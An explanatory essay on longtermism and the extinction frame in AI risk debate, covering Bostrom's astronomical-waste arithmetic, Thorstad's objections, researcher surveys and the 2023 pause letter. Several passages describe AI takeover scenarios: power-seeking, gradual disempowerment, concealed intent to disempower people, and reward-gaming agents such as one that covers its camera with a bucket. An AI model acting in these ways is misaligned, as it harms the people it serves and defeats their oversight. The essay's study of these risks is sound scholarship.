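# Longtermism and the Extinction Frame in the AI Risk Debate

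## What longtermism, existential risk and extinction mean

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A group of philosophers around Oxford University coined the name in the late 2010s. They reason that, if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and that present choices can affect whether those people exist and how well they live. Strong longtermism holds that the long-term future matters most in the most important decisions we face today, so the interests of later generations can outweigh those of the living in these decisions. A government could act on the weaker view by spending somewhat more on defences against pandemics. Some longtermists argue in public only for the weaker view, because they are more confident of it and think it recommends mostly the same actions for now.

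Longtermist ideas reached the debate about artificial intelligence largely through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The movement funds and staffs much longtermist work. Not every effective altruist is a longtermist, and many give to malaria prevention instead. But the movement has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity on a par with nuclear weapons, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That concern helped make human extinction a leading theme in the public debate about AI.

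### Extinction and existential risk

Extinction is the death of all human beings. Existential risk is a wider term that covers the risk of extinction and of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term in 2002, defines it as the risk that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will end too early or permanently lose its chance of a desirable future. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as the risk that humanity's long-term potential will be destroyed. Three imagined outcomes show how the terms differ.

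| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes, for both Bostrom and Ord |
| A world dictatorship that never ends | No | Yes for both, if it closes off most of what humanity could have become |
| Humans die out and AI successors flourish | Yes | Perhaps not, for either |

A dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. A regime that fell after two centuries would be horrific, but humanity could still recover from it.

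The outcome with AI successors is harder to classify. Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines that humans build. Ord writes that "humanity" should include any new moral agents that humans create. So under both definitions, every human being could die without an existential catastrophe, provided that the successors' future is good enough. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that someone might deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, for example because they hope that wiser and more numerous posthumans would replace us. Anyone who cares chiefly about the people who died will still call the outcome a catastrophe, however good the successors' future is.

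Writers on AI use "existential risk" in different ways. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses the common abbreviation "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Other writers include a permanent loss of human control. The sceptic Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad to extinction, and separates the danger that AI kills humanity from the danger that AI dominates it. His complaint is fair, because two people who both put the risk at 10% may have different events in mind.

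### Three separate claims

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some aspects over others. The extinction frame presents AI risk mainly as the risk that AI kills everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a nearly pure example. Its single sentence puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

People who argue over this frame often treat three claims as one: that future people count heavily in our decisions, that AI has a real chance of killing everyone, and that warnings about AI should lead with that chance. Each has to be judged on different evidence. How much future people count is a question for moral philosophy. The chance that AI kills everyone depends on how the technology develops and how people handle it. What a warning should lead with depends a good deal on the audience and what the speaker wants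 them to do.

A person can hold any one of these positions without the others. Gowers argues for worrying about extinction without relying on longtermism. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he calculates, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is the present world population, a little over eight billion, times 0.001. Bostrom's much larger figures include people who might live later. A longtermist may think that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and worry more about engineered pandemics or lasting tyranny. Someone else might accept both the moral importance of future people and the danger from AI, but still begin a leaflet with fraud or job losses because readers find those easier to believe.

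The oddest combination of views is to favour extinction warnings while doubting that extinction is likely, but it is coherent. A person who wants governments to regulate AI for other reasons might find fear of extinction useful, though spreading it might not be honest. Benthall, who supports regulation and thinks the extinction arguments are weak, admits to perhaps benefiting from that fear.

### How AI is supposed to be able to cause extinction

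The basic argument is that AI systems become more capable than people and have different goals, and that people then lose control of them, with fatal results.

One proposed route to such capability comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers could do the same without any one program rewriting its own code, as long as each round of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. The paper treats it as uncertain whether AI systems could sustain this process with little human direction, which would take more than helping with research, even helping a lot.

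Developers often train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but the reward may not match what the developers want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both agents were very simple, and one of the main disputes is how far their failures carry over to much more capable systems.

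The step from odd goals to loss of control relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's version holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Power over people is one candidate. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has built this into an argument of six steps, which Thorstad sets out. By 2070:

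1. it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals;
2. there will be strong incentives to build them;
3. systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy;
4. some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways;
5. the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power;
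6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the six probabilities. Moderate disagreement about the steps can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. A reader who gives every step 80% arrives at about 26%, and one who gives every step 60% arrives at about 5%.

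Carlsmith's argument ends in disempowerment, so it needs a further step to reach extinction, usually one about resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on how an AI with no particular ill will towards people might use the things they live on, or the atoms of their bodies, for something else. The same paper cites Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues for a slower route, "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over one social system after another without any single seizure of power. AI might also help someone make a lethal virus. Benthall objects that the direct hazard in that case is the virus, and that anyone who takes it seriously should support public health institutions at least as strongly as rules for AI.

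Thorstad disputes the middle step of the argument. Money helps with almost any goal, yet few people rob banks, because they care about other things as well. Someone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and everything else so little, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no good argument for that. Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people mean by their instructions. It is much weaker evidence of how a more powerful system would act, since, as Thorstad grants, a system that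 wanted to disempower people would have no reason to announce it. The objection leaves the argument unproven, which is all that Thorstad claims.

### What AI researchers estimate

With the argument unsettled, much of the public debate has turned to expert opinion. People usually cite the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, some 15% of the roughly 20,000 they contacted. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods lists those results as still to come, and scholars were still using the 2023 figures in November 2026.

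Each respondent received one of several versions of the extinction question at random. The most general version, which 1,321 people answered, asked how likely it is that advances in AI will one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares their answers with those of 241 AI models, and reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the human answers. The middle 90% of human answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean far above the median, so "researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%" are both accurate, but neither shows how much the researchers disagree. Because the question also covers disempowerment, none of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone.

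Worried people may have been more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the result. It also suggests that expertise had little effect on the estimate, since people who had hardly considered the matter gave the same one. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. They are opinions expressed as numbers, and are most useful for rebutting the assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried.

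Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a self-selected audience at Harvard, where the median attendee chose the 40% to 60% band when asked a similar question before the event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals, from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that such personal estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026.

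*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of survivors, so these figures are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

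### The harms that compete for attention

Few AI researchers name existential risk when a survey asks what worries them most, rather than asking for a probability. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and included the open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs. Bias and privacy were each named by around 4%. A further 4% named alignment and control, or keeping AI in line with human values, which some people would count as part of the worry about existential risk.

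O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers for probabilities, which they say treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that its survey had a higher response rate than theirs, 15% against 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that figure matches the share of invited people who started the questionnaire. The answers they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations.

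These results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction or something like it at 5% and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because it is happening now or because there seems to be more people can do about it. The 3% measures which worry comes to mind first, so it isn't the share of researchers who think the danger is real.

Most of the worries on that list are present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do. The main ones in the public debate are biased decisions, job loss, surveillance, fraud and harm to children. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a fixed list of negative effects, they most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had picked the same three in an earlier official survey. Critics of the extinction frame, as Scientific American describes them, fear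 that speculative scenarios draw discussion, research and regulation away from harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. This distraction claim is about how talk of extinction affects attention, money and regulation, so no estimate of the probability of extinction can settle it.

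## Bostrom's argument from future generations and how it reached AI

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater. At today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave some 80 million. Measured by deaths alone, the second war is about 1% worse. But the survivors of the first war could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years, and the second war would prevent all of those lives.

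In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives could be at stake if people eventually settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, 10²³ potential lives would be lost for every century that settlement was delayed, or more than ten trillion a second. Including minds simulated on computers raises the figure to about 10²⁹ a second.

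Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes almost nothing, while extinction wastes everything. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million. He argues that utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being should make reducing existential risk priorities "one, two, three and four". Effective altruists adopted the phrase "astronomical waste", but according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they mostly use it for what extinction would waste rather than what delay would.

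### The arithmetic and its premises

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes a version without space travel or simulated minds, in which one billion people live on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the sum:

- A billion people for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.
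- One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸.
- Lowering the risk of extinction by that amount saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation.

So a reduction too small for anyone to notice would be worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

All the difficulty in this multiplication lies in its four premises. First, a life half a billion years from now has to count as much as a life today. Second, adding people with good lives has to make the world better, and future lives have to be good on average. Third, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ people has to be worth as much as saving a hundred million people for certain. Fourth, the reduction in risk has to last, because the chance that humanity misses the whole billion years must fall by 10⁻⁸.

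Philosophers dispute the premise that future lives count equally less than any other, and the sum is extremely sensitive to it. If each year's well-being counts 1% less than the previous year's, the billion-year future has the weight of only a hundred years, or one billion lives, and Bostrom's hundred million expected lives shrink to ten. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the conclusion could survive some discounting. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that even a modest discount on later well-being would defeat their argument, but they reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such a discount. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of academic economists with expertise in the subject agreed with the philosophers.

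### Why AI comes out ahead

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers, give the most careful version of the argument. They compare ways a society could spend its money, using malaria bednets as the benchmark. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives $100 could save by making the far future more likely to go well, using three figures for the number of future people. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity lasts about another million years on Earth, with no digital minds and no settlement of space.

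| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 lives | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 lives | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 lives | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, only AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets. The calculation starts from a chance of at least 0.1% that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century. Greaves and MacAskill add their own estimate that $1 billion, well spent, would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the probability of such a catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is worth a billion lives at that population size.

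The AI figures also have the least evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on how much good AI safety spending does. They rely on expert opinion for the size of the danger, including an early survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, and only on their own judgement for the effect of the money. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, the lowest population figure would give 0.001 lives per $100, well below the figure for bednets. They call that combination of numbers unreasonable, admit that others will disagree, and list the cost-effectiveness estimates among the weakest points of their case. The argument favours AI so strongly because their guesses about the danger and the effect of spending are large compared with the measured risk from asteroids, and someone can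 doubt those guesses without disputing any moral philosophy.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. It could be sound for a foundation with a billion dollars to give away and still have little bearing on most of what people and governments do.

### Whether anyone loses by not being born

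On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the people who die, but those who would have lived later never exist and so lose nothing. Bostrom worked through this view in 2003. If extinction takes an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, it belongs in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it becomes a very important aim without outranking all the others. (Some writers now argue that lives already under way are enough to justify large efforts at prevention.)

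Bostrom then added that some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, perhaps because doctors learn to stop ageing. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore accept some extra danger to get those benefits before today's people die. Someone who counts all possible future people should always choose safety over speed. The two could disagree about how long to wait for a new technology even if they agreed on every fact about it.

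Greaves and MacAskill respond to the person-affecting view with examples about AI that don't depend on extinction. An AI that seized power might settle the stars with an enormous population of digital minds. A dictator might use AI to crush every rebellion and then hand control to a machine with the same ideology, which could run society for as long as civilisation lasts. In both futures a great many beings exist whatever we do, and the question is how well they live. Most moral theories imply that it is better for them to live well, including those on which creating extra people has no value.

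This reply, the philosophers' best to their most familiar critics, works for those two futures if digital minds can be conscious and their welfare counts. It does not work for the future in which AI kills everyone and no one exists afterward. The reply therefore defends AI safety in general, but the extinction frame, which concerns that last future, remains open to the objection.

An option can also be best without anyone having a duty to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argue for a duty using the principle that when the stakes are very high and the sacrifice comparatively small, one ought to choose something close to the best option. Mogensen rejects this principle in *Staking Our Future* and adds a problem about identity. What we do now affects who meets whom and which children they have, so a worse far future would contain different people from a better one. The people in the worse future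 could hardly complain that we had harmed them, since they would not otherwise have existed.

Greaves and MacAskill respond to this line of thought with the example of climate change. Nearly all of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. Anyone who thinks that governments ought to act on the climate must therefore already accept duties to such people. That seems right, but it is less clear that the example supports a duty to make sure that future people exist at all. The philosopher Émile P. Torres has also charged that longtermism would justify atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument would do so, and hold that high stakes do not excuse everything.

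### Tiny chances and unknown effects

Greaves and MacAskill think one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail is through its use of very small probabilities. They describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times more people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it always demands such gambles when the possible benefit is large enough.

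This worry applies to Bostrom's 2013 paper. In its most extreme passage, he gives a 1% chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ years of simulated human life. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

One defence is that refusing such gambles also causes problems. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of bets that begins with a certain good outcome. Each later bet offers a much larger prize with a very slightly lower probability. Someone who prefers the first bet to the last must, if their preferences are consistent, at some point refuse to move to the next bet. They then turn down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in probability, which also looks unreasonable.

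The other defence is that the probabilities are not so tiny. People put on a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks them fanatical. A reduction of one in 100,000 for a billion dollars is ten times larger than that. But the comparison applies better to governments than to individuals. A donor who gives $10,000 to the same cause buys a reduction of one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that few ordinary decisions depend on probabilities that small. This is a problem for a movement that recruits mostly by asking individuals for donations and careers. Bostrom's example of 10⁻⁸ is also only a hundredth of the seat-belt risk.

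Other objections hold that we are clueless about the distant future. Even a trip to the shops can change who is born centuries later, for better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out, because nobody has reason to expect good ones more than bad ones. They give more attention to a second example. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. We too may be missing something just as important.

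They answer that people can only act on the considerations they have, and that money for AI safety is at least more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. This is a modest claim about a whole field's average effect. It is probably true of some spending, such as research into detecting deception in AI systems, but it is much less obvious for an organisation that tries to make AI safe by building powerful AI first.

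### Whether the danger passes

Thorstad's objection is the most damaging to the arithmetic because he grants nearly everything else in the argument. He grants that future people count in full, that more good lives are better, and that expected value is the right guide, but he disputes that a small reduction in risk now secures the whole future.

A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity would have to survive every one of them. If the risk is the same in each century, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all requires a risk of less than two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. The seemingly negligible change in Bostrom's example could therefore require making the world about a hundred thousand times safer, permanently.

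In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of making a single century safer. If each century of human life has value *v* and carries a risk of extinction *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% this comes to four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% to nearly a thousand. If someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f* and later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the initial level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it started at 20% or at 2%, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century.

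Bostrom's future contains a billion lives in each century. If we take 10⁻⁸ off this century's risk, the gain depends on how dangerous the later centuries are:

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives gained |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| None for a billion years | 100 million |

Only the last row reproduces Bostrom's answer. If later centuries become more valuable as population and welfare grow, the estimates still fall short of his while risk stays high. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only four and a half centuries like ours.

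Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain, because people who escape a plague may die in a war. Thorstad applies this to a well-known estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

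A believer in the large numbers can reply that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". On this view, risk is high now because our technology has outgrown our wisdom, but it will soon become very low and stay there. Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short. If the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.01% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if they last fifty centuries. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. The one who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on surviving, while the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

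Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are too weak. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow in patience, prudence and unity, but says little about how such growth could reduce the risk by a large factor. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise argument that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the risks that most worry longtermists, such as AI and engineered viruses, come from new technology.

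In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises the possibility that AI itself could end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad doesn't answer this reason for expecting safety, and says in a footnote that the subject is too large for the paper. But someone who fears AI above all is likely to rely on it, since it would make the arrival of superintelligence the moment that decides the whole future. The argument from future generations can then give them an enormous reason to work on AI safety, but only if they assume a forecast about AI that is at least as speculative as the danger.

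### From mailing lists to laboratories

People feared that machines might destroy humanity long before Bostrom made his argument. Muehlhauser (2012) begins a timeline of the idea in 1863, with the novelist Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts that the writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 of the "physical extinction of the human race". Bostrom's argument, which multiplies future lives by small probabilities, added a reason to rank such dangers above every other good cause, even those with far better evidence behind them.

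The two ideas came together largely online. In the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an internet community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI, founded the Singularity Institute, at first to build a safe superintelligence and only later to concentrate on the dangers. Peter (2007), a stock-market speculator, recommended Bostrom's paper in a Bayesian Investor Blog post titled *Astronomical Waste*. He filed the post under artificial intelligence, although the paper is mostly about settling space. A single blog post is slight evidence, but it shows that one reader had already made the connection. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as the key funders of these early efforts.

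Bostrom gained an academic base in 2005, when the entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom and an early recruit, Anders Sandberg, lodged in Parfit's house. The institute's first main subject was the ethics of human enhancement, and it turned towards AI in the early 2010s, as the technology improved. Bostrom was then writing a general book on catastrophic risks, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the book. Katja Grace and others also started a project at the institute that became AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of researchers.

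Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough's article draws on interviews with former staff and was published in Asterisk, a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor. These sources are good evidence of who worked where and who provided the funding, but weaker evidence of how much the institute changed the world.

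*Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, became a bestseller and won praise from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Musk called superintelligence our greatest existential threat and gave $10 million for research into its dangers, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter with Hawking and Musk among its signatories. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Press coverage was less restrained, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* complained in 2015 that headlines offered readers either doom or a reprieve from it.

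Burden writes that the publicity around Bostrom's book "may have contributed" to the money and attention that followed, and the evidence supports little more than that. From 2012 onwards neural networks were improving quickly at recognising images and playing games, which would have made people think harder about powerful AI even if Bostrom had written nothing.

The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 is better evidence because the founders explained their reasons. Earlier that year, Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had also called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the post, he ranked AI above an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Parfit also gave special weight to disasters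 that leave no survivors. Altman's ranking is the closest thing to a trace of the philosophical argument in the founders' own words, though he could have arrived at it without reading any philosophy.

Musk gave another account under oath in April 2026, in a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk once asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence submitted before the trial shows that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to develop AI more safely than the profit-driven companies. Axios' *Musk casts himself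 as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) adds that Musk claimed he took his fears about AI to President Obama the same year, and conceded on the stand that xAI, his own AI company, is for profit.

Musk had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Even if his account is accurate, he objected to the death of humans out of loyalty to humans, not concern for future generations. Page, as Musk describes him, would accept human extinction if AI carried on. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe leaves room for that view, provided the successors' future went well. Hawking's warning does not mention trillions of unborn people either. The fear of extinction spread in these years, mostly without the moral argument that had made it a priority for philosophers. Bostrom's book is documented to have reached several of these people, but their own statements only weakly support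 the inference that they acted out of concern for the distant future.

OpenAI is also a hard case for the claim that efforts to make AI safer are more likely to help than to harm. Its founders said they wanted a safer alternative to Google, and they created one of the companies that now lead the race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI has paid for safety research but has also intensified competition. Nobody has a way to weigh these effects against each other, so the company may have raised or lowered the risk of extinction overall.

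Effective altruists, by contrast, openly gave the argument as a reason to act. Bostrom gave a talk called "Astronomical stakes" at the movement's San Francisco conference in 2015. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tells readers that "our first priority should be to survive", because a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research, and conclude that AI safety is the better choice. In 2021 they described Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation with a special focus on the risks of superintelligence, on which it spent under $30 million a year. That was little money for a problem they thought could decide the future of civilisation, but it was enough to support many of the people then working on it. Some researchers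 from the same circle went on to work for AI companies. Jan Leike, who had spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute, later led alignment work at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.

Ord, who worked at the same institute and had helped to start effective altruism, presented the case to a general audience in *The Precipice* in March 2020. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten, far higher than for any other single cause. Both figures are personal judgements and cover other existential catastrophes as well as extinction. Ord also argued from the interests of people alive now and from what we owe earlier generations, so a reader could share the alarm without accepting Bostrom's calculations. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech about climate change at the United Nations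 General Assembly in 2021.

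## The 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit

The Future of Life Institute began the public argument of 2023 with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm caused by AI.

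The letter presents the dangers as four questions: whether to let machines fill the news with propaganda, whether to automate even fulfilling jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Propaganda and job losses were familiar worries by 2023, while the fears of replacement and lost control came from the literature on existential risk.

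A footnote in the March 2023 pause letter cites twelve works, covering different kinds of risk, as evidence that AI poses serious risks. They include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, as well as an early estimate of how language models might affect the labour market. The footnote also cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that criticised the race to build ever larger language models and warned that their fluent text leads people to imagine a mind behind it.

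More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The count later passed 31,000. Few signatories worked at the leading laboratories, none of which agreed to pause. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relays a report that the list at first included fake entries for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping.

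### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Four researchers publicly rejected the letter three days after it came out. The institute had cited their work alongside Bostrom's. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they accused the institute of spreading fear and hype about imaginary digital minds. They wrote that such hypothetical risks are the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores the harm AI systems already do.

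They asked for rules to ensure that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media, that developers disclose their training data and model designs, and that developers are legally responsible for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs.

The critics' claim that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" goes too far. The institute asks four questions in the letter, one of them about propaganda, and objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But it doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data, and it treats most harms as future choices when companies were already making them.

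The deeper disagreement is about responsibility. The institute described systems that nobody, not even their creators, could understand or reliably control. Gebru and colleagues replied that this language makes software sound like an independent actor, when accountability belongs to the people who build it. This is a fair point even if superintelligence is possible. A regulator worried about extinction would want much the same disclosures from developers as one worried about biased lending.

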